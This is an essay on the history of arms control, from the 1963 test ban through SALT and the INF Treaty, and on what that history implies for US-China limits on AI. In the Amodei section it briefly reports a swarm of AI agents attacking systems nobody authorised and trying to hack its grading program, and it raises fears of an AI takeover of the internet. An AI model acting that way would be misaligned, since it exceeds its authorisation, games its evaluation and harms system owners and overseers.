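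They concluded that governments could not ban all military AI, any more than nineteenth-century states could have banned industrialisation. But they thought governments could ban particular uses if the rules were clear and each side could check the other's compliance. Armed forces give up a weapon more easily before they rely on it, but that is also when governments know least about what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out their own policies. They would begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. Lamberth and Scharre also recommend starting with dialogue and easy agreements. They note that the leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. Chinese developers now match a leading American model within months, so diplomats may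 not have that much time to reach agreements on AI.

The United States and China have agreed on only one limit on AI, which is that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Neither can easily observe whether the other complies. The agreement may last anyway, because no leader has much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that either government would give up a use of AI that it valued.

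### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan that sounds like arms control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies improve their models more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which could soon outrun human understanding. His second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

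His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

Most of this argument concerns the safety of the technology, not stability between rivals. Schelling worried about a danger that came from the rivalry. If either superpower had disappeared in 1960, the fear of surprise attack would have ended. But an uncontrolled swarm of AI agents would threaten Americans even if China had no AI.

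China matters to Amodei's plan mainly because it restricts how far American companies can slow down. He says any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" those companies hold (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they lost that lead, he warns, Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). To protect the lead, he would withhold advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and crack down on unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had already argued in May that democracies must lead in AI. In November, Amodei again rejected a pause and supported both coordinating with China on safety and keeping export controls (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

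The Cambridge school recommended competing while cooperating, so Amodei's wish for a lead does not by itself set him apart from it. He differs in what he offers the other side. Schelling's stable balance gave both countries a second-strike capability, whereas Amodei offers Chinese leaders some protection from runaway AI but none from American superiority. Shultz objects that such talk inflames relations with the country whose help the United States most needs. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) supports a deal but doubts that China would accept one that kept it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement.

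China matters more than Amodei's plan suggests, even by his own figures. He says that slowing down might greatly reduce the danger if it gave an extra year or two, but an American lead of only months cannot provide that time. Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States should therefore pause research now to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate.

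### Three proposals under one name

Much of the confusion about AI arms control comes from using the term for different things. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of military AI applications posing substantial risks to public safety, deterrence or the global balance of power. Their prominent example is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. MAIM fits their definition poorly because it relies on threats and could operate without any agreement.

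Some proposals would limit military uses of AI, such as drones that choose their own human targets. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. These limits would not affect civilian AI, and they have the most precedents, since governments have restricted weapons and their uses for more than a century. But small drones are cheap, so a ban on them would have to include many countries besides the United States and China.

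Other proposals would limit the development of AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training and restrict dangerous research. Members would monitor one another by tracking AI chips, and people could keep using present-day AI. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Few companies and countries can train the most advanced models, so fewer would have to agree. However, past treaties offer less guidance for these proposals. The industrial-age treaties that Lamberth and Scharre studied did not restrict the underlying science. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation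 Treaty does restrict access to the technology behind a weapon, but it deals with physical materials that inspectors can count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats a verified pause as arms control and finds the historical model inadequate. Anthropic had noted that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 3, both racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, because the winner gains lasting dominance, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and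 an agreement would last only if a country that cheated could expect a quick response. If racing alone is worth 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI, restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. The risk of losing control therefore matters even to an official who cares only about the rivalry, because it makes winning worth less.

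A third group of proposals sets rules of conduct for both sides without restricting their AI programmes. Examples include rules for uncrewed ships, advance notice of tests, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than elsewhere in either field. It also judges that governments are unlikely to rebuild the old system of treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and there are now three major nuclear powers to satisfy. Rules of conduct are easier to accept because each side gives up little, but they do nothing to stop one side from pulling ahead. A working hotline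 would not show that either China or the United States would accept a cap on training.

### What supporters have to show

Agreed rules of conduct might be enough if AI could start a war between the two countries only by accident. The case for limits depends on the further claim that fear of the other side's AI could lead a government to attack, as fear of a first strike might have done in the Cold War. Governments would also have to distinguish the capabilities that increase that fear from those that make both sides safer, although the same model may have both kinds. And each would need a way to check on the other without giving away the secrets it was competing to protect.

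Leaders in both countries would also have to prefer restraint to the lead they hope to gain. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he does not, at least for now. Even if leaders on both sides did, supporters of arms control would have to answer two objections that predate AI: that it makes building weapons respectable, and that a country practising it gives its rival an advantage.

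## The objection that arms control legitimizes arms buildups

Some advocates of disarmament believe that arms control does harm, because an agreement to limit some weapons gives governments permission to build the rest and reassures the people who might have stopped them. Alva Myrdal, who ran Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, made the best-known case in her book *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She accused the United States and the Soviet Union of conniving to keep the arms race going. In 1972 the two countries had concluded the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks by signing the SALT I agreements, which limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. Myrdal called the result "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race", as quoted in the Kirkus Reviews review of her book.

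Myrdal had also led Sweden's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva. In *Two Disarming Choices*, Time's article on her share of the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize, she described those years of negotiation as "a kind of occupational therapy" and said the two superpowers had really been "on the same side".

In *New Roads to Disarmament*, Myrdal (1967) put general disarmament in "the most distant future" and asked for four freezes first. One would fix the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The others would stop the weapons improving through a complete test ban, end the production of material for bombs, and limit missiles and missile defences. Myrdal accepted modest steps, but objected that the superpowers were actively promoting only the freeze on the number of nuclear countries, which was the only one that asked them to give up nothing.

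Myrdal also thought both sides had long had enough missiles. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982), she cited estimates that 100 to 200 long-range missiles, or at most about 400, would deter an attack, and said that everything beyond this had made the world less stable. Schelling, by contrast, calculated that a force of 800 missiles was harder to destroy than one of 400, but he assumed that each attacking missile could destroy at most one other. Once a missile carried several accurate warheads, extra missiles could help an attacker more than a defender, which made Myrdal's view the stronger one.

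### A treaty for the countries that already had the bomb

The freeze on the number of nuclear countries became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Myrdal objected to the draft because it would make five countries what she called "licensed" members of a club. According to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, she asked in 1966 why an eleventh commandment against nuclear weapons should "only be valid for some". Sweden could build a bomb, and US defence secretary Robert McNamara counted it among the countries that might soon do so. Myrdal argued that a complete test ban and an end to making bomb material would prevent new nuclear powers from emerging just as effectively, while also binding the existing ones.

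Hedley Bull saw the same bias. Cameron (2020) quotes him in *What History Can Teach* as writing that the treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s reduced the danger of nuclear war in a way that preserved "the existing distribution of power". Cameron agrees that the treaties protected the two superpowers' dominance, but he thinks this helped to prevent war. His main example is West Germany. The 1963 test ban made it harder for any country that signed to develop a nuclear bomb, and Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb so much that the US secretary of state thought they might go to war over one.

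In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine do today, which supports Cameron's side, although the treaties are not the only reason. American promises to defend allies also gave those allies less reason to build their own. Myrdal's charge of unfairness still holds, however, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament measures without naming any particular step or date.

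### Testing after the 1963 ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allowed them underground. At the time, the journalist I. F. Stone wrote that peace had broken out. In The New York Review of Books in 1970, he called the treaty a delusion, because the arms race had "merely moved underground" and total testing had grown.

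Stone charges that a treaty channels arms building into whatever it still permits. The yearbook table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* gives counts that can be used to check this claim.

| Country | Atmospheric and underwater tests, to end of 1963 | Underground tests, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric and underwater tests, from 1964 | Underground tests, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
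| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |

The Soviet Union moved its nuclear tests underground after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States had begun to do so before the treaty, and 43 of its 47 tests in 1963 were underground. According to yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, US tests rose from 153 in 1959–1963 to 229 in 1964–1968, while Soviet tests fell from 138 to 75. The earlier period is also an unusual baseline because it includes almost three years when neither country tested, followed by a rush of tests. The two countries conducted 175 tests in 1962 alone, compared with 73 in 1968, their busiest year after the treaty.

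Stone's claim about what the tests achieved is better supported. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that testing since 1963 had made the difference between having the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles and having systems "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Both missiles carried multiple warheads (MIRVs), which SALT I later left unrestricted. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls that omission a mistake. Without the test ban, though, the United States could have developed the same warheads and also tested them in the atmosphere. The treaty can be faulted for failing to stop these warheads, but that is a weaker criticism than saying it produced them.

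### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

A stronger version of the objection concerns the concessions made to get a treaty approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could probably have defeated the test ban by testifying against it. In June 1963 they had judged that a ban on all tests would be incompatible with national security unless it permitted small explosions and provided on-site inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963). They attached conditions to their support for the narrower treaty.

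The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated August 12, listed four safeguards. The United States was to run "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting violations. Senators wanted a guarantee, which Kennedy gave in a letter of September 10. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the letter was instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and through him the Senate, which approved the treaty 80 to 19. McNamara told senators the treaty would prolong American technological superiority. Stone concluded that the administration had sold the treaty "not as a victory against the arms race but as a victory in it".

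The safeguards did not speed up testing. American underground tests averaged 50 a year in 1962 and 1963, and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Chiefs obtained a promise that the pace set during the crises over Berlin and Cuba would continue afterward. According to U.S. Department of Defense records, they were still citing the safeguards in 1977 in support of an "aggressive" underground programme.

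Still, the safeguards were not all permanent. President Ford relaxed the requirement to be ready for atmospheric tests in 1976, and Congress dropped it in 1993. Another safeguard, better detection, helps to enforce a ban as well as to compete under one. Safeguards also do not guarantee that a treaty will be approved. When the Senate considered a ban on all tests in 1999, the treaty came with six updated safeguards and the support of the Joint Chiefs, but it lost by 48 votes to 51.

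Cameron adds that new American weapons reassured allies that the United States would still defend them, which gave those allies less reason to build nuclear weapons of their own. On his account, part of the buildup that followed the treaties helped make the treaties work. That answers the charge of bad faith, but it means accepting that the treaties and the buildup were linked.

### Weapons built to be traded

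Governments sometimes fund a weapon to have something to give up in negotiations. Critics reply that a weapon gains supporters once it exists. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, backed a new generation of cruise missiles partly as a bargaining chip for the next round of SALT. The Pentagon came to value them, and an air-launched version entered service in 1982.

Other missiles of the same generation did get traded. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own missiles of similar range. Deployment began in 1983, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished the whole class on both sides. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. This is the best case for building weapons as bargaining chips, because the United States gave up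 fewer missiles than the Soviet Union did. But a later essay in The New York Review of Books argued that neither side had needed the missiles for deterrence, since East and West had deterred each other before the missiles arrived and continued to do so while they were being destroyed under inspection.

The two cases suggest that a weapon works as a bargaining chip when the state that owns it would rather have the agreement than the weapon. Officials asking for money have a strong incentive to claim this preference, and legislators cannot easily check the claim until the weapon exists.

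### How public fear faded

Disarmers cared about public opinion because they thought it moved governments. The History News Network quotes John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, admitting that popular pressure for arms limits "cannot be resisted" without losing the goodwill of allies and many Americans. A treaty that satisfies the public too soon may use up the pressure needed for the next one.

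American opinion after 1963 fits this account well. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

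The treaty was not the only cause of the decline. Boyer later told Studio C Chicago that a succession of treaties and talks gave millions of people the sense that the issue was "under control", but also that Vietnam and Watergate had drawn attention away. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also cites exhaustion after a decade of campaigning. Vietnam cannot explain the first part of the decline, because the student convention failed a year before American combat troops landed there. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already describing a changed mood in January 1964. He attributed it to the test ban, the easing of the Cuban conflict and signs of better relations with Moscow.

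Stone pointed out that the campaign had worked because radioactive strontium was turning up in children's milk. The treaty removed the strontium but left the missiles, which frightened people less because they could not picture their own deaths in a nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs had foreseen a similar loss of public concern. Their most serious reservation was that "euphoria in the West" would weaken support for defence spending, and the safeguards were partly meant to prevent this. The president guaranteed continued support for weapons in writing, but gave no such guarantee for disarmament.

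The calm did not last indefinitely. A large protest movement arose in the early 1980s, and Myrdal welcomed it in her Nobel lecture.

### What would have happened without the treaties

Defenders of arms control say that critics make the wrong comparison. According to a National Institute for Public Policy analysis of SALT I (2022), defenders compare the limits with the forces that each side would probably have built in the next five years without an agreement, and deliberately ignore the forces that existed when the talks began. Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers and is forecast to build up to 1,500 without a treaty. A ceiling of 1,300 counts as a reduction of 200 from the forecast, although the country ends up with 300 more than it had. Both descriptions are accurate, but the reduction depends on the forecast, and a government that wants its treaty approved can inflate it.

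The comparison is easier for the test ban. The superpowers conducted 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 and none after 1963. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a tentative official finding that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. They call the treaty a public health success but agree with the disarmers that it made underground testing routine.

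The most likely alternative to the partial treaty was probably more testing in the open air. Critics can reply that a ban on all tests was possible, since Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev had hinted at two or three. But the Chiefs' opposition would have made ratification very doubtful, and the Senate rejected a complete ban even after the Cold War had ended. Even Myrdal, who was already warning that the superpowers might use their freedom to start a new phase of the race, called the partial treaty "our greatest disarmament success so far" in 1967.

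The defenders' other main reply is that cuts followed the INF Treaty. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the protest movement, argues in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that treaties helped to curb the arms race, but he gives much of the credit to popular pressure. The end of the Cold War also contributed, as Bull's view of politics would suggest.

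Scholars have since revived the disarmers' complaint. In *Arms Control for the 21st Century*, Cooper and Mutimer (2011) noted that two decades of new thinking about security had largely neglected weapons and their control, and they used science fiction as a metaphor for the classical approach. *Who stole disarmament?* criticizes nostalgia for the period of deep cuts, arguing that the end of the Cold War gave nuclear weapons a new justification as a hedge against an uncertain future. The cuts were limited, since none of the five "licensed" powers has disarmed, but the drop from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 still matters.

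### Calls to halt AI

In the AI debate, the demand for a halt comes closest to the disarmament position. In October 2025 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The proposed coalition to cap training computation would turn that demand into a treaty. Lifland's suggestion that the United States should pause research first and then negotiate resembles the unilateral steps Fromm proposed in 1960.

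On this view, Myrdal's complaint applies to much of current AI diplomacy. She asked whether an agreement requires the leading powers to give up anything they want. A government can point to a dialogue, a common testing standard or a promise of human control over nuclear weapons while it goes on building more powerful AI systems. The promise of human control doesn't require them to give up anything they want, so it resembles the non-proliferation pledge, which she thought the superpowers favoured because it required them to give up nothing. Shared tests might resemble the safeguards, by defining an acceptable way to continue building. But AI companies already test their models and would go on building without a common standard, just as the United States was already testing underground before 1963.

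The concessions made to win consent are easier to see in Amodei's plan, which pairs a slowdown with tighter restrictions on chips for China. An advocate of a halt could fairly describe the plan as a way to stay ahead at a safer speed. His concern with keeping the American lead resembles McNamara's case to the Senate for the test ban.

Public worry about AI is already widespread. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a February Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. The nuclear test ban calmed the public without slowing the arms buildup, and an AI treaty could do the same. It might calm people less, though, because the test ban ended the fallout that had frightened the public, while an incident hotline would change nothing most people would notice.

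Those who favour modest steps usually answer that a halt cannot be achieved. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because a country that broke out of it could gain a decisive advantage. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. He thinks a country would hold back from building one only if it thought the chance of disaster was well above 50 percent.

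The essay disputes the 50 percent figure. Let *W* be the gain from winning the race, *D* the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and *p* the chance that it does. If neither country builds, each gets 0. A country whose rival is holding back gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* by building, which is worse than 0 when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, a risk that Amodei and Elon Musk have both called realistic. Above the threshold, restraint is again the better choice for a country that expects the other to hold back, so an agreement would depend more on assurance than on punishment. Under this model, a halt is possible in principle, but only if the government leaders who sign treaties believe in the danger, not just company executives.

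Ash's other point, that building a superintelligence is the same as using it, may help his opponents. The Cambridge school answered the disarmers by arguing that rivals could keep dangerous weapons and make them safer to own. If Ash is right, rivals could not do this with superintelligence, and a rule about how to race towards it would be of little value. His argument does not apply to ordinary military AI such as uncrewed patrol boats, where rules of conduct can prevent accidents whether or not anyone halts the larger race.

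Nuclear testing gives some support to Lamberth and Scharre's advice to start with easy agreements. The partial ban of 1963 led to a ceiling of 150 kilotons on underground tests in 1974 and to a complete ban in 1996, and the United States and Russia have not tested since the early 1990s. Myrdal's precedent for new technology was the 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. She praised it because governments had acted early, when she thought a decisive turn was still possible. The step-by-step approach to testing took 33 years to produce a complete ban, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force.

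## The objection that arms control gives away advantage

Myrdal objected that arms control let the superpowers go on building weapons. Critics with the opposite politics object that it makes the more law-abiding country stop while its rival keeps building them. They think wars begin when an aggressive government sees a chance to win, so peace depends on that government's opponents being stronger. On this view, an agreement that treats both sides equally can make war more likely.

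These critics can point to real losses. The historian John Maurer notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. But the United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan the stronger position there. Japan later cheated on the treaty. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, adds in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington defence research institute, that the United States never built all the ships the treaty allowed, and that the negotiations encouraged this neglect.

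Edelman's more recent example is the INF Treaty. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop missiles that the treaty banned. American officials spent about five years, under two presidents, trying to bring Russia back into compliance. The United States left only in August 2019, after observing the ban for about a decade longer than Russia had intended to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) blames the hope that arms control will improve relations. It argues that officials who believe this want to protect the process, so they are slow to act on violations and keep observing the agreement themselves. Russia did have another motive, since China, Pakistan and others were building missiles that only Moscow and Washington had given up.

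### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray, in *House of cards* (1992), turned such complaints into a general theory, which he called the Arms Control Paradox. He argued that the more strongly countries are moved to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, so they can agree on arms control only when they don't need it. David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the example of the United States, which could easily reach agreements with Britain and France but has no use for them.

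The paradox rests on Gray's view that countries arm because they are in conflict, and that "they do not fight because they are armed". He thought wars come from conflict between governments that want to overturn the existing order and those that organise to stop them, which limits on weapons do not resolve. Trachtenberg applies this to the present, arguing that Russia and China want to replace an order that the United States wants to keep. He would continue talking to both, but would not expect the talks to produce useful limits.

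Gray's paradox is true by definition if the evidence that two countries are hostile is their failure to agree, or if any agreement they do reach is taken to show that relations had already improved or that the agreement was unimportant. To test the claim, one has to judge how hostile the countries were before the talks and decide in advance what would count as an important agreement.

Even then, the paradox is compelling only at the extremes. Suppose hostility *h* runs from 0 to 1, the value of an agreement rises in step with it, and the chance of reaching one falls in step with it. The expected benefit is then *h* × (1 − *h*), which is zero between close friends and between countries set on war, but reaches 0.25 halfway between them. Gray could reply that the chance of agreement falls much faster than this, leaving little benefit in the middle, but the historical record on that is mixed.

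Edelman's account mostly favours Gray. The naval limits slowed an arms race in the 1920s and collapsed in the 1930s, when Germany and Japan rearmed. The deepest nuclear cuts came after the superpowers' dispute over Europe had largely faded. But the superpowers agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and Edelman finds the case for arms control more persuasive in crises than in arms races. The Cambridge school wrote for countries that are deeply hostile but don't want to fight. Brennan had conceded that his argument would fail against a government that had decided on war.

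Schelling and Halperin also anticipated Gray's point about causes. They agreed that weapons reflect conflicts, but thought the size and character of armed forces also shape the fears that keep a conflict going. Jervis gives a practical reason for concentrating on weapons. Some causes of war, such as the number of great powers, cannot be changed, so analysts looked for causes that could be, which may be worth addressing even if they are minor.

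Amy Nelson uses the phrase "arms control paradox" for a different problem. When technology and the number of competitors are changing fast, countries have a greater need for agreements that reduce uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes those agreements harder to reach. If uncertainty is also the main obstacle to agreements on AI, better information could help the United States and China even if they remain hostile. It would not help if Gray is right that the hostility itself is the obstacle.

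### What American officials wanted from SALT

Many critics of arms control thought the United States had been naive. One complained, in testimony printed by the U.S. Senate in the early 1970s, that Washington had treated the SALT negotiations as a cooperative process in which both sides would gain, when it should have treated them as a competition. Maurer's research in the Nixon administration's archives shows that senior officials were competing all along.

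In May 1969 Kissinger wrote to Nixon that an agreement could preserve equality with the Soviet Union "at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Defence secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted more than an edge. They believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they proposed a system with a dozen major sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie to approve it.

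Laird and Packard then changed their position on arms control, though not their aim. If Congress would pay for only two sites, they wanted a treaty that limited the Soviet Union to the same number. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted low limits, because they thought missile defences were destabilizing. The United States proposed one or two sites for each side in April 1970, and Soviet negotiators agreed at once. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four sites, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It then proposed putting interceptors beside every American missile silo while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon rejected that proposal because he had concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits. The 1972 treaty allowed both sides the same small number of sites.

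The Pentagon won some concessions. Maurer reports that its officials insisted on keeping a test site, although a total ban would have been easier to check, and on a clause allowing either side to withdraw. The Soviet delegation and the American supporters of stability both thought the clause unnecessary. Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready.

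This is good evidence that powerful officials wanted advantage, but weaker evidence that the government as a whole did. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, describes Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal to support détente, their policy of easing tension with Moscow, and caring little about its details. The American files also don't settle what Soviet leaders wanted. Maurer thinks they too sought some margin of superiority, but calls the evidence limited and mixed.

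His findings are a problem for both the critics and the Cambridge school. The United States signed with its own interests in mind, and its signature did not mean that it had accepted Schelling's goal. Officials who disagreed about the treaty's purpose could still support it, because those who wanted stability got limits immediately and those who wanted advantage expected to benefit later.

### The pursuit of nuclear superiority

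Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) covers American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979. Green set out to explain why the superpowers kept improving their arsenals after each could destroy the other. According to the usual theory, mutual vulnerability should have made extra weapons pointless and arms control easy. Thomas Mahnken, introducing a discussion of the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, says it documents a disconnect between that theory and how American policymakers behaved.

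Green argues that American policymakers had sensible reasons to compete. Small improvements in accuracy or submarine detection could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. Policymakers also could not be sure that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war was unwinnable. A 1975 intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union probably expected its shelters to preserve a core of political and economic leaders. And in disputes such as the one over Berlin, both sides might see themselves as defending the existing order, so neither could count on the other to back down first.

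Green thinks Washington used arms control as part of this competition. American officials feared the Soviet Union would win a contest of numbers, since Congress was reluctant to pay for one, but they were confident in American technology. So they sought limits on the number of weapons while keeping the freedom to improve accuracy, cruise missiles and multiple warheads. Green concludes that leaders chose the arms race because they thought it served their purposes, and that neither the armed forces nor the defence industry forced it on them.

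Critics accept much of the archival evidence but dispute what it proves. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who took part in the roundtable, objects that the leading theorists of mutual vulnerability were giving advice, not predicting behaviour, and already knew that Washington had ignored them. Green replies that advice also implies a prediction, because it assumes that a government that rejects it is acting irrationally, and he had found rational reasons for rejecting it. Sagan also doubts that civilians controlled as much as Green thinks. In the 1970s, presidents wanted to be able to spare Soviet cities in a limited nuclear war. Officials discovered in the 1980s that military planners had defined "city" so narrowly that an attack meant to spare the cities would have destroyed them.

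George Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, disputes the claim that nuclear competition brought benefits. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. The alert did not change Soviet behaviour. Perkovich also finds no sign that the nuclear balance affected the later wars in the Middle East, Angola or Afghanistan. He credits the treaties with helping to avoid a more wasteful arms race, though that claim also depends on guessing what would have happened without them.

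Green admits that the United States never escaped mutual vulnerability, although he thinks it came close. He defends the effort for its peacetime benefits, such as reassuring allies and drawing Soviet money into areas where the Soviet Union competed badly. His evidence therefore shows that American officials wanted superiority and thought the attempt worthwhile, but not that the attempt made war less likely.

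### Aschenbrenner and the problem of breakout

The AI version of the objection applies even if neither government is naive or unusually aggressive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that even governments that understood the danger would be unable to keep an agreement, because "breakout", a rapid effort by one side to escape the limits, would be too easy and the reward too large.

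Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years of military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thought that superintelligence, working as billions of tireless scientists, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or more could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and a lead of months might be enough. He thought such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and factories run by robots could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

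Aschenbrenner did not think all arms control was unstable. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. At very low numbers, or while technology is changing quickly, a country that cheats can overtake the others. Schelling had made nearly the same point in 1960 about hidden missiles in a nearly disarmed world. Aschenbrenner was applying a Cambridge argument against disarmament to an agreement on AI.

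The argument depends on timing. Let *B* be the number of months a cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage, *D* the number before its rival notices, and *R* the number the rival then needs to catch up or stop the effort. Cheating pays only if *D* + *R* is greater than *B*. If *B* is 12, *D* is 3 and *R* is 6, the rival responds three months before it is too late. If *B* is only 6, the rival is three months late. Thousands of warheads in reserve made *B* very long in the 1980s, and Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make it very short.

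His conclusion needs several premises, which later sections examine:

| Premise | Section |
|---|---|
| A short lead in superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear-armed rival. | Could fear of a rival's AI breakthrough start a war? |
| Limits on a military technology cannot last while it is changing fast. | What the 1972 ABM Treaty shows about restraining a destabilizing technology |
| A country could hide a breakout until its rival had no time to respond. | Can limits on AI be checked without exposing secrets? |
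| Each government would rather win than accept shared restraint, and expects the same of the other. | What the United States and China mean by strategic stability |

Specialists dispute the claim about nuclear forces in particular. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether very capable AI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it mainly spreads such power, the first country to build it would have less to gain from breaking an agreement. But if the premise is only partly true, a government may still cheat for a large advantage that falls well short of total victory.

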